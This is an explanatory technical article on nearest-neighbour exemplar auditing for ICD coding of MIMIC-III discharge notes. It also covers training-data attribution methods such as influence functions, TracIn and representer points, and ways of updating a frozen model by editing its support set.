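The rule that uses only the nearest case's score tests the matching. It replaces the network's score for the new note with its score for a different patient's note, and F1 on the 50 codes falls only from 0.663 to 0.643. The network therefore treats the new note and its nearest match in much the same way. This is partly built in, because the search compares the same numbers that the network uses to compute its scores. The result doesn't show that a doctor would find the two patients alike.

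The method was of little use for rare codes. A macro score gives every code equal weight. On all 8,921 codes, the network's macro F1 was 0.040, with a precision of 0.062 and a recall of 0.029. Requiring a true positive lowered the F1 to 0.029. Schmaltz and Beam quote a calculation that a system with perfect results on the 500 most common codes and zero on the rest would score only 0.052. The network could therefore still have done well on common codes, but its low macro score means it almost never found the rare ones.

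The labels limit the results too. ICD-9 codes serve billing, so a missing code does not prove that the patient lacked the condition. Conversely, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, point out that some notes in MIMIC-IV, the successor dataset, have codes for conditions that the text never mentions. A "true positive" neighbour could therefore have the right label without containing any evidence for it.

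All the notes came from one hospital, and Schmaltz and Beam posted the study as a preprint. They did not test the method with clinicians or professional coders, so the study can't show whether four short excerpts would help someone catch an error, or how long they would take to read.

### Automated coding since 2020

These results were competitive in 2020. On the 50 codes, the network had a micro F1 of 0.663, compared with 0.633 for the best earlier system in the comparison. On the full set it scored 0.467, below the 0.539 of CAML, a network that learns a separate attention pattern for each code. Schmaltz and Beam had tuned their networks for the quality of the top few suggestions, and on that measure the network came close to CAML. On average, 70% of its first eight suggested codes were right, compared with 71% of CAML's.

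Newer systems perform better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trained older and newer systems on the same version of MIMIC-III. They divided the notes differently from Schmaltz and Beam and left out the rarest codes, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.

| System in Wang and colleagues' comparison | Micro F1, 50 codes | Micro F1, full set |
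|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 62.5 | 44.2 |
| PLM-ICD, built on a pretrained language model | 68.1 | 59.7 |
| Best language model after extra training on coding | 73.6 | 56.6 |

The best model on the 50 codes has four billion weights. Wang and colleagues trained it first on coded notes and then by reinforcement learning, using the F1 of each list of codes as the reward. Its precision of 75.6% is about the same as that of Schmaltz and Beam's network, and its recall of 71.7% is 13 points higher. With prompting alone, the same model's best F1 was only 18.2.

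Rare codes are still hard to predict. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) reports a micro F1 of 0.693 on MIMIC-III codes with more than 500 training examples, but only 0.194 on the more than 5,000 codes with ten or fewer. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write out the codes for a note, and the models' macro F1 on all MIMIC-III codes stayed below 12%.

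Some of the progress on rare codes comes from using the official coding guidelines rather than past patients. On a sample of 150 MIMIC-IV notes, Yock and colleagues found that PLM-ICD scored 0.656 on common codes and 0.227 on rare ones. CodeSeeker, in which a language model works through the guidelines, scored 0.607 and 0.560 with Claude Opus 4.6. It almost completely failed on a separate set of injury and external-cause codes, where a coder has to combine several linked codes. Still, its result on rare codes points to a weakness of exemplar auditing. A neighbour search can find few matches when only three past patients have a code, whereas the guidelines cover codes that no stored patient has.

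The four-neighbour comparison is not obsolete just because its scores are old. Schmaltz and Beam argue that one could freeze a stronger network and place it under the layer that produces the exemplar vectors. Their early attempt with BERT gave clearly worse results, probably because BERT had been trained on text very unlike discharge notes. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could train a language model to learn when to look up similar coded cases.

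### When the nearest case is a poor comparison

The search finds notes that the network represents similarly, but two notes can have similar representations for reasons that have little to do with disease, possibly including layout. MIMIC-III discharge notes contain standard headings, which the preprocessing merges into the text. In the haemodialysis example, the true negative and the matched word in the new note both came from lists under "major surgical or invasive procedure", and both lists began with "intubation". The shared heading and the words next to it may have contributed as much to the match as the treatment did.

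The half of the vector that describes the whole note can have a similar effect. For three of the four codes that Schmaltz and Beam show for the overdose patient, the nearest case was someone who had attempted suicide. That makes sense for the depression code, but the nearest patient for the breathing-tube code had cut his wrist, and doctors may have intubated him for a different reason. Because the two notes are similar overall, a reader could trust the breathing-tube match more than they should.

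Style could matter more in a support set drawn from several hospitals. If each hospital has its own template, the nearest cases may come mostly from the new patient's hospital. They would then also reflect that hospital's coding habits, and a code could look well supported because one department records it routinely. MIMIC-III cannot show how often this happens, because it covers a single hospital. A team with data from several hospitals could check whether neighbours come from the same hospital more often than expected by chance, and then repeat the search with the headings removed.

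The preprocessing also removed every item without letters, including numerical test results. A creatinine of 0.9 and a creatinine of 6.0 both became "creatinine", although the first is usually normal and the second suggests severe kidney failure. The network can distinguish such patients only if other words in the notes reveal the difference.

The shares can also make a match look better than it is because, like the weights in the nearest-neighbour formula, they do not show whether all the cases are far away. The reader therefore needs the raw distance as well. Schmaltz found that matched words had similar features and contexts, at least when the distances were low.

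Rare codes are also a problem because one of the four groups can be empty. The method gives an empty group a very large distance, and so a share of almost zero. If a code has no stored false positives or false negatives, only two groups remain, and the nearer one automatically gets a share of at least 0.5. It would pass the 0.4 threshold even if the other group were just as close. Longer vectors also tend to have larger distances between them, which makes the shares more extreme. The network for all codes uses vectors twice as long as those in the fifty-code network, so the 0.4 threshold may not be equally strict for both.

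The nearest labelled case can give false confidence when it comes from the same patient. The MIMIC-III data in *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng et al.) contain 52,723 notes from 41,126 patients, so more than a fifth of the notes come from a patient's second or later stay. Doctors often copy a patient's history from one note to the next. If an earlier stay is in the support set, it may well be the nearest case, with almost the same wording and the same codes for chronic conditions. It then looks like independent support from a similar patient, when it is the same patient and the new note may repeat its mistakes.

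Schmaltz and Beam require the four retrieved cases to come from different notes, but those notes could still belong to one patient. A hospital could store a patient identifier with each vector, allow only one case per patient, and mark any match from the current patient's earlier stays. Such a match might still help a coder check a chronic condition. In a test of the method, though, each patient's notes should all be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the results would partly measure how well the network recognises patients from the training set.

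## Other ways to trace a prediction to training data

The nearest stored case is the past patient whose representation in the network is most similar to the new patient's. It does not show what the network would have predicted without that past patient in the training data. Influence methods try to estimate this, and the patient they identify as most influential can be a different one.

### Similar cases and influential cases

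Suppose a hospital fits a straight line to data from five past patients to predict how long a patient will stay from one blood value. For a new patient with a value of 4, the line predicts 2.0 days.

| Past patient | Blood value | Days in hospital | Distance from new patient | Prediction without this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
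| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4.0 |

D is the most similar patient, with the same blood value and a stay of four days. But the prediction depends most on E, the least similar patient. The other four patients lie exactly on a line, and removing E doubles the prediction. D is useful to a clinician looking for a comparable patient, but someone trying to find out why the prediction is so low needs to see E, whose record may contain a typing error.

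If E's record appears twice in the training data, the prediction is 1.9 days. Deleting one copy raises it only to 2.0 days, but deleting both raises it to 4.0. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that removing one case at a time is for this reason a poor test when the data contain near copies, as hospital notes often do. Adding the effects of the two single deletions doesn't help, since together they account for less than 0.2 of the 2.1-day increase. Many practical methods still score a group by summing its members' scores, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes near-duplicates as a known problem for them.

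### Influence functions

Measuring influence directly would mean retraining the network once for every training case, or 8,066 times for the fifty-code network. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result from the trained model alone. If the training set has n cases, removing case z changes the loss on a test case t by approximately

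$$\Delta L(t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Each ∇L is a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the loss on that case changes as that weight changes. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A positive result means that z helped the model on t, because removing z would increase the loss on t.

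The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other training cases limit the shift in the weights when one case is removed, an effect Koh and Liang call "resistance". In a direction where the loss curves steeply, even a small shift would worsen the fit to many of the remaining cases, so the weights hardly move. With a single weight and a gradient of 1, a curvature of 10 gives a shift of 0.1/n, and a curvature of 0.1 gives a shift of 10/n.

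The formula assumes that removing one case leaves the curvature unchanged. For patient D in the example, it estimates a change in the prediction of −0.4 days, close to the true −0.5. For E, it estimates +0.16 when the true change is +2.0, so it would wrongly rank D as more influential. The slope of the line depends almost entirely on E, and removing E changes the curvature a great deal. One case rarely has this much influence on a model trained on thousands, but it might for a diagnosis with only three recorded patients.

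The fifty-code network has 1.5 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than two trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by repeatedly computing its product with a vector, which takes much less computation. On handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86.

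Koh and Liang also tried the method on medical data, using logistic regression to predict readmission for 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficients did not make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 variables had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. For one misclassified child, however, the influence estimates showed that each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The diagnosis is impressive, but Koh and Liang had planted the fault themselves, and their model was much simpler than a deep network.

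### Gradient tracing and representer points

Garima and colleagues avoid the Hessian by following the training process. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much the training steps that used case z lowered the loss on test case t. A step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), so it lowers the loss on t by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. With a step size of 0.1 and gradients of (2, −1) and (1, 1), the reduction is 0.1. In practice, the method uses k saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

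$$\text{TracIn}(z,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L_i(z) \cdot \nabla L_i(t)$$

TracIn credits each copy of a duplicated record for its own training steps, so neither copy reduces the other's score. However, the score does not predict what would happen without the record. TracIn treats the training set as fixed and follows the weights over time, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains. Using only some checkpoints may also reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and a hospital that bought a finished network may have no checkpoints.

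TracIn did well at finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to the most plausible wrong class. They then ranked the images by how strongly each influenced its own loss, since a network can usually fit a wrong label only by learning from that image. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and representer points found fewer than half in their top fifth, although the comparison used only the last layer of the network. A hospital could search for doubtful codes this way, but unusual patients with correct codes might also rank high.

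Representer points are closer to the nearest-neighbour formula, because they also write the output as a sum over training cases. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, show that if the last layer has a penalty λ on the squared size of its weights, and training has brought its gradient to zero, the scores for test case t are exactly

$$\Phi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

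Here f is the vector that enters the last layer, so each training case contributes its similarity to t multiplied by a weight α. With the usual softmax loss, α is proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. A training case whose true class received a probability of 60% therefore counts forty times as much as an equally similar one whose true class received 99%. The nearest-neighbour formula instead gives most support to neighbours that the network classified confidently and correctly.

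Few networks meet the zero-gradient condition, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the original network's outputs. The formula then no longer uses the true labels. Garima and colleagues object that the refitted network may not be faithful to the original, though in the one check that Yeh and colleagues report, the fit had a correlation of almost 1. Yeh and colleagues' method took 0.1 seconds to score all training images for one CIFAR-10 test image, while influence functions took 267 seconds and returned only zeros for over 30% of test images.

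Negative contributions can be the most informative. A network that classified animals mistook 12 of 181 antelope photographs for deer. The same four training images were among those that counted most against "antelope" in all 12 cases. Each of the four showed an antelope next to another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labeled only as the other animal. A chest X-ray that shows two diseases but is labeled with only one could plausibly cause the same kind of error.

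### Fragile estimates and recent repairs

The correlation of 0.86 came from a tiny network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, retrained briefly without each one, and compared the estimated ranking with the ranking from retraining. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss.

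| Network | Digits: highest loss / median | CIFAR-10: highest loss / median |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 / 0.82 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.09 |

These figures are rough, since each comes from a single test image. In the small network alone, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Still, the estimates were clearly worst for ResNet-50, the deepest network. The correlation also fell from 0.97 to 0.51 on a small flower dataset when Basu and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

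On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15. Part of the problem was the measure used to check the estimates. Two more passes through the complete training set lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) therefore re-examined the measures and procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

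Researchers now usually remove random groups of cases instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on many random subsets. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that approximating the inverse-Hessian step more accurately significantly improves attribution.

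*MAGIC* (2025) differentiates the test loss back through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) describes its predictions of the effect of removing data as near-perfect. *MAGIC* avoids the noise that affected the ImageNet test by fixing every source of randomness, so it predicts how one particular training run would have turned out. Each test case takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining one prediction for each of the 1,729 test notes in the fifty-code study would take as much computation as 5,200 to 8,600 training runs. *MAGIC* also works only for smooth training procedures, in which a small change to the data weights has a small effect on the result.

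Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by combining test cases. One pass back through training on the sum of two patients' losses gives the sum of their influence scores. A few well-chosen combinations, each with an additional forward pass, can yield approximate scores for many patients. Their two algorithms beat the other computationally feasible methods on a small image network and on a language model with 92 million weights, but large reductions in computation still make the scores less exact.

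The method that agrees best with retraining is not necessarily the best one for a reader. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results, in which BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share, does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. It also cites a finding that simple similarity measures match influence functions on text classification. For discharge notes, neighbour search may therefore work nearly as well with much less compute.

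### Building the comparison into the network

All these methods explain an already trained network, whereas a prototype network is designed to compare its input with training cases. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019), using photographs of birds and cars. Their network turns each patch of an image into a vector and measures its distance to a few learned prototypes per class. For each prototype, it converts the smallest distance d into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A final layer adds up these similarities to score the classes. During training, the method replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so a reader can see the patch behind every prototype.

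Barnett and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to breast masses on mammograms. Their model compares the edge of a mass with prototypes for different types of edge, such as smooth or spiky, and predicts malignancy from the resulting scores. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some training images, and training penalised prototypes that responded outside those areas.

Cynthia Rudin, who worked on both models, argued for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the network everywhere, because it would then be the network itself, and that the reader doesn't know where the two differ. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her argument is strong against heat maps, and against neighbours shown beside a score that does not depend on them.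 It is weaker against Schmaltz and Rasooly's formula, because they deploy the approximation itself.

A prototype network's explanations are also incomplete. The network computes distances from deep-layer features, so two patches may match on brightness when a radiologist would assume they match on shape. The radiologists' markings limit which regions the model uses but not which features it measures there. A handful of prototypes may leave out a rare presentation, while a support set can include every past patient. Someone training a new image model for a narrow task should probably build in the comparison with prototypes, but this doesn't help a hospital that already has a network it wants to keep.

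### Retrieval by the model that classifies

Some decisions depend on a document as well as on past cases. In *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) trained one BERT model to find evidence sentences in Wikipedia and use them to decide whether a short claim was true, false or unverifiable.

The search has three levels. The model first encodes the claim and each candidate sentence separately and keeps the 100 sentences with the closest vectors. This is fast because many claims can share the same sentence vectors. It then reads the claim together with each remaining sentence, which is slower but more accurate, and keeps up to five. Finally, it combines the claim and these sentences with each possible label, and the closest match determines the answer. On development data, the complete evidence ranked at the top for 37.8% of claims after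 the first level and 74.1% after the second.

The model classified 70.4% of the hidden test claims correctly. A larger BERT that saw only the claims reached 57%, and the best system at the time, which combined several models, reached 76.9%.

Schmaltz and Beam also stored a vector for each labelled training decision, made from the differences between the vectors for the claim and the evidence. Close matches therefore tend to have the same relation between claim and evidence, even if their topics differ. This second memory let them correct answers without retraining the model. When someone had rewritten the evidence sentence, the model was right only 52.5% of the time, little better than chance between two labels. They added labelled examples with rewritten evidence to the memory and, for such claims, replaced the model's answer with the label of the nearest added example. Accuracy rose, but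 only to 67.1%, and the method works only if the claims with rewritten evidence have already been identified.

In a hospital, the claim might be that a patient meets a criterion for a diagnosis, and the evidence might come from the patient's record or a guideline. A guideline passage can justify the answer, but it does not show how well the model performed on similar patients, so the system would still need the memory of labelled decisions. Schmaltz and Beam did not test this on medical text.

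### Choosing a method

Similar cases, from a support set or from prototypes, are the most useful for a clinician assessing one patient. A data team looking for wrong labels has good reason to try TracIn if it kept the checkpoints. Retraining without a particular group of records is the most direct test of whether they cause an error, and it may take less computation than *MAGIC* when there is only one group to test. A hospital without the original training data cannot use the influence methods to trace a prediction back to that data, but it could still match new patients against its own support set.

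| Method | Access needed | Cost | Faithfulness to the network | Support for updating | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour matching | Internal vectors and labelled cases | One search per prediction | Exact for the last step if the formula replaces the network | Add or relabel stored cases | Discharge notes from one hospital, for matching without the formula |
| Influence functions | Weights, gradients and training data | High per prediction | Good in small models, often poor in deep ones | Shows which cases to fix before retraining | Readmission of diabetic patients, with logistic regression |
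| TracIn | Checkpoints, gradients and training data | Moderate, no Hessian | Follows training, does not predict removal | Finds likely label errors before retraining | None in the original study |
| Representer points | Last layer and training data | Very low after a short refit | Exact for the refitted last layer | Shows which cases to fix before retraining | None in the original study |
| MAGIC | The full training run, which must be smooth | Three to five training runs per prediction | Near-perfect for one fixed run | Predicts the effect of removing cases | None in the work described here |
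| Prototype networks | Control over training | A new or adapted model | Built in, but the deep features stay opaque | Usually needs some retraining | Breast masses on mammograms |
| Coarse-to-fine matching | Control over training, documents and labelled evidence | Four to five days of training on one graphics processor, then a three-level search | The closest match is the prediction | Change the documents or the stored decisions | None, tested on Wikipedia claims |

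## Updating the model without full retraining

Correcting one mistake by ordinary training changes weights that many other predictions depend on. With the nearest-neighbour formula, the answer also depends on a list of stored cases, and a person can edit an entry in that list without changing the network's weights.

### Adding, relabelling and removing cases

In the earlier example with three neighbours, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The nearest case has the label +1, the score is about 1.03, and the prediction is positive. Suppose a reviewer finds that this nearest patient never had the disease and changes the label to −1. The network's output for that patient is still 0.9, so the patient's contribution to the score falls from 0.665 × (0.9 + 1) = 1.264 to 0.665 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.067. The other two neighbours still contribute −0.098 and −0.135, so the score falls to about −0.30 and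 the prediction becomes negative.

Relabelling a neighbour shifts the score by twice the neighbour's weight times γ, the parameter that sets how much true labels count. Here γ is 1 and the shift is 1.33, enough to reverse a prediction with a score of 1.03. With 25 neighbours of equal weight, each relabelling would shift the score by only 0.08, and reversing the same prediction would take 13 relabellings.

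The table compares this with the other two edits.

| Edit to the support set | New score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | Positive |
| Relabel the nearest case as −1 | −0.30 | Negative |
| Remove the nearest case | −0.47 | Negative |
| Add the new case itself, with the label −1 | 0.30 | Positive |

The third row assumes that the next-nearest case is at distance 4, with an output of 0.8 and the label +1. In the last row, the model has made a mistake, the hospital has stored that case with its correct label, and an identical case arrives. The stored copy is at distance zero and gets two thirds of the weight. But if the network's output for it was 0.8, it contributes only 0.665 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.13, because the wrong output nearly cancels the correct label. The previously nearest case still contributes 0.46, so the model repeats its mistake.

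Three stored copies would reverse the prediction, and so would a single copy if γ were 2. However, Schmaltz and Rasooly fit γ to reproduce the network's outputs, not to make corrections effective, so a hospital that wants to edit its support set should check how large γ is.

Schmaltz's more cautious option uses the network's own flags and only filters them through the nearest stored word. It responds more directly to corrections, because one stored counterexample at distance zero is enough to block a flag. But since the filter can only remove flags, no edit can make it find an error that the network missed.

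In an earlier version of the grammar paper, Schmaltz also notes that users could mark stored sentences to be ignored, or attach an explanation to a stored case for later readers. They could store cases without labels and have the model decline to answer when one of these is the nearest match. A hospital with a new scanner could store its first images this way, before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses.

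### Experiments with fixed weights

The main test of adding cases used the grammar networks. Schmaltz mixed 2,000 correct sentences from news articles into the test set of learners' essays. The networks had trained only on essays and flagged many correct words in the news text as errors. He then added 50,000 other news sentences, all labelled as correct, to the support set without changing the networks' weights.

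The table shows the results for the network trained on sentence labels. For comparison, Schmaltz trained a network on the essays and the 50,000 news sentences together. BERT stayed frozen in both cases, so this retraining changed only the layers on top of it.

| Model | Support set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | None | 21.8 | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| Formula | Essays | 24.7 | 35.5 | 26.3 |
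| Formula | Essays and news | 43.6 | 30.9 | 40.3 |
| Filtered flags | Essays | 29.2 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Filtered flags | Essays and news | 56.4 | 23.5 | 44.1 |
| Network retrained on essays and news | None | 26.6 | 40.1 | 28.6 |

Judging by these figures and the number of errors in the essays, the larger support set cut the formula's false alarms from about 6,800 words to about 2,500. The formula's results also improved for the other two networks, from 27.0 to 46.3 for the one trained with the min-max loss and from 41.0 to 52.6 for the one trained on word labels.

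Retraining helped much less on the mixed test set, and it lowered the score on the original essays from 45.0 to 39.6. Schmaltz suggests that the network did poorly because correct sentences now heavily outnumbered those with errors in the training data. Rebalancing the data might have helped, so this comparison probably understates how well retraining can work.

The edit was meant for the news sentences, but it also reduced the number of real errors that the formula found, from about 2,240 to 1,950. All of these losses were in the essays, because the news sentences contain no errors.

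The news test was also easy. The added sentences and the news sentences in the test all had the same label, so it was enough for the vectors to show that a word came from a news article. In a hospital, a new group of patients rarely all have the same diagnosis.

Schmaltz's second test, on film reviews, needed labels of both kinds. The task was to find the words that make a review positive, using reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse their verdict. With 1,700 original reviews in the support set, the filtered flags scored 15.8 on rewritten reviews. Replacing the originals with 1,700 rewritten reviews raised the score to 18.3. A network trained on both original and rewritten reviews scored 33.2 with the same filter and support set, so changing the support set gave only a small part of the improvement possible with training.

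A small support set still helped on another set of reviews, which researchers had rewritten. The network scored 12.3 alone and 16.4 with a support set of only 490 reviews. Half of those 490 were rewritten reviews, but none came from the researchers' set.

More detailed labels helped most. When Schmaltz kept the 1,700 original reviews but labelled their individual words, the score on rewritten reviews rose from 15.8 to 28.2. The equivalent for discharge notes would be to mark the words in each stored note that justify its codes. Experts would have to do the marking, but the network would not need retraining.

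### Why the model is only "modestly updatable"

In the abstract of the 2021 paper, Schmaltz calls the result a "modestly updatable" version of the original model. Schmaltz and Beam likewise say that changing stored labels can update a model "in some settings". Updating is limited partly because suitable cases must be in the support set before the new patients arrive. An edit also cannot change which cases count as neighbours, because the frozen network determines that.

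The second limit is that the formula uses nothing about a new patient except the exemplar vector. If two patients have the same vector, they get the same score from any support set, however many cases it holds and however accurate their labels. For example, the discharge-note network never receives creatinine values, so if two notes differ only in that value, no edit to the support set could give one of them a code for kidney failure and not the other.

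More often, the vectors for two diseases will partly overlap. If 15 of a patient's 25 neighbours have one disease and 10 have the other, correcting a few labels may shift the balance, but the model will still give nearly everyone in that region the same answer. If the neighbours are still mixed after reviewers have checked the labels, the network needs new features, which it can only learn through training.

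A new diagnosis raises a further problem because the formula needs the network's output for each class, and the network has no output for a class it never learned. A hospital could drop that term and rely on the labels alone, but the network was not trained to learn features that distinguish the new disease from similar ones. Relying on the labels might still work if the disease looks very different from everything else in the support set.

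### Deleting a patient's data

Even after a hospital removes a patient's entries from the support set, the network's weights still reflect any training on that record. All the other stored vectors also reflect it, because the same weights produced them. The patient's data may also remain in the calibration set, in backups, and among the cases used to set the formula's parameters.

The most direct way to remove a deleted record's influence from the weights is to retrain without it. Retraining takes less computation if the hospital plans for it. For example, the hospital can divide its patients into ten groups, train a separate network on each, and combine their answers. It then needs to retrain only the network that used the deleted record. However, each network learns from only a tenth of the patients, which is a serious drawback for rare diseases.

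Deletion is simpler if the hospital uses a network trained elsewhere and keeps its own patients only in the support set. To delete a patient's data, the hospital only has to remove the stored entries and repeat the small fits that used them. This approach protects only the hospital's own patients, and it works only if the network represents them well.

### What to re-estimate after an edit

Editing the support set leaves the stored vectors valid because the network stays frozen, but it invalidates results that depend on neighbours. Schmaltz and Rasooly estimate the reliability of a prediction from calibration cases with the same predicted class, a similar distance to training and a similar agreement count. The agreement count is the number of consecutive training cases, starting from the nearest, that the network classified correctly and that share the predicted class. An edit can change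 all three properties for calibration cases as well as new patients, so the hospital has to match every calibration case against the edited support set again.

In the three-neighbour example, the agreement count is 1 before the relabelling, because the network classified the nearest case correctly and the second one wrongly. After the relabelling it is 0, because the network's output for the nearest case now contradicts its label. The new prediction may be right, but a count of 0 places it among the least reliable predictions, which is reasonable when the network and the label disagree.

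Distance thresholds also need checking, because adding cases can only shorten the distance to the nearest one, so more predictions will fall within a fixed limit. A denser support set also reduces the gaps between neighbours. If the gaps in the example shrank from 1 to 0.5, the nearest case's weight would fall from 0.665 to 0.51 at the same temperature. Adding one case to thousands hardly matters, but adding 50,000 might.

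Refitting the temperature after an edit could partly undo the edit. The original procedure adjusts the formula until it gives the same answers as the network, and those answers still include the mistakes that the edit was meant to correct. The hospital could instead fit the temperature on cases that the edit does not affect, or fit it to true labels and accept that the formula is no longer an approximation of the network.

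A bad edit is easy to miss in an overall score. If the edit causes errors on 10 of 1,729 test notes, the share of notes with an error rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Having someone read every test case whose prediction changed is more useful. This is manageable because, under the formula, a prediction can change only if the edited entry is among the case's K nearest entries before or after the edit.

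Before editing an entry, the hospital can also count how many test cases have it as a neighbour. In high-dimensional data, a few stored cases are often neighbours of many others, so a mistake in one of them can affect many predictions. A new label that contradicts all the closest stored cases is also worth checking, though it may be correct for an unusual patient.

If the hospital logs its edits and uses exact search, it can restore the previous support set and reproduce the previous scores. It should replace its test cases from time to time, because keeping only the edits that pass the same test gradually tunes the model to that test. The hospital also needs to monitor new patients separately to decide when the model needs an update.

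### Changing the network instead

The smallest change to a model's output is recalibration, which adjusts how a score becomes a probability. Suppose a network predicts an average pneumonia risk of about 20% for patients at a new hospital, where the true rate is 10%. If nothing else differs, subtracting 0.81 from every score before the sigmoid corrects for this, and a predicted risk of 50% becomes 31%. The hospital can estimate the shift from fairly few cases. With 200 patients, 20 of them with pneumonia, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6.5% to 15%.

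Recalibrating by subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the order of the patients, so it cannot fix a network that ranks a sick patient below a healthy one. Moving the decision threshold has the same limit. Schmaltz moved the threshold for the grammar network using 1,000 sentences with marked errors. Precision rose from 48% to 64%, but recall fell from 37% to 23%.

Refitting the last layer can change the order. In the fifty-code discharge-note network, that layer has 6,202 weights and constants for each code. Thirty new examples of a code are far too few to set them freely, so the refit must keep most of them close to their old values. With more data, training only the top layers can work well. Schmaltz trained the added layers of the grammar network on 28,700 sentences with word labels, and F0.5 rose from 45 to 59. On film reviews, new layers on a frozen BERT reached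 91.8% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when other researchers trained all the weights of the same network.

Adapters are small sets of new weights inside a frozen network. A common type adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds 16,384 weights, or 1.6% of the original number. Removing the adapter restores the old network exactly. While the adapter is in use, it changes the inputs to the memory layer, so the hospital has to recompute every vector in the support set. Otherwise, it would be comparing new patients with outdated representations of earlier ones.

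Direct editing changes existing weights to correct a single answer. In its simplest form, it takes the vector k that enters a layer W for the wrong case and changes the layer so that k produces a chosen output v:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Any other input x then receives a share k·x / k·k of the same correction. With k = (2, 1) and x = (1, 2), that share is 4/5. Max-pooled vectors like those in the discharge-note network contain no negative numbers, so almost any two have a positive dot product, and nearly every patient would receive some of the correction. More refined versions choose a change that affects typical inputs less. In the nearest-neighbour formula, an edit can affect only patients who have the edited case among their neighbours.

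Full retraining can teach the network new features and new classes, but it can also remove abilities that nobody is testing. This happened in Schmaltz's film-review networks even though BERT was frozen. Training on 3,400 original reviews gave 88.7% accuracy on rewritten reviews and 77.8% on Twitter messages. When rewritten reviews replaced half of the training set, accuracy rose to 96.5% on rewritten reviews but fell to 64.2% on Twitter messages. With a smaller version of BERT, accuracy on Twitter messages fell by only about two points, so the size of the loss is hard to predict.

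| Method | Labelled data needed | Risk to earlier skills | Stored vectors afterwards | Use in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-set edit | One case or more | Limited to cases with edited neighbours | Still valid | Schmaltz tested it on essays and film reviews only |
| Recalibration | Often a few hundred cases | Order of patients unchanged | Still valid | Long-standing practice for clinical risk scores |
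| Refitting the last layer | Many cases per class | Moderate, may affect every case in a class | Still valid, but outputs need recomputing | Common when adapting image networks |
| Adapter | Usually hundreds or more | Moderate, ends when the adapter is removed | Need recomputing | Used to adapt language models to clinical text |
| Direct editing of weights | One case or more | Hard to confine to similar cases | Need recomputing if the edit is below the memory layer | Developed mainly on factual statements |
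| Full retraining | The full training set plus new cases | High if tests cover only the new data | Need recomputing | The usual way to build medical networks |

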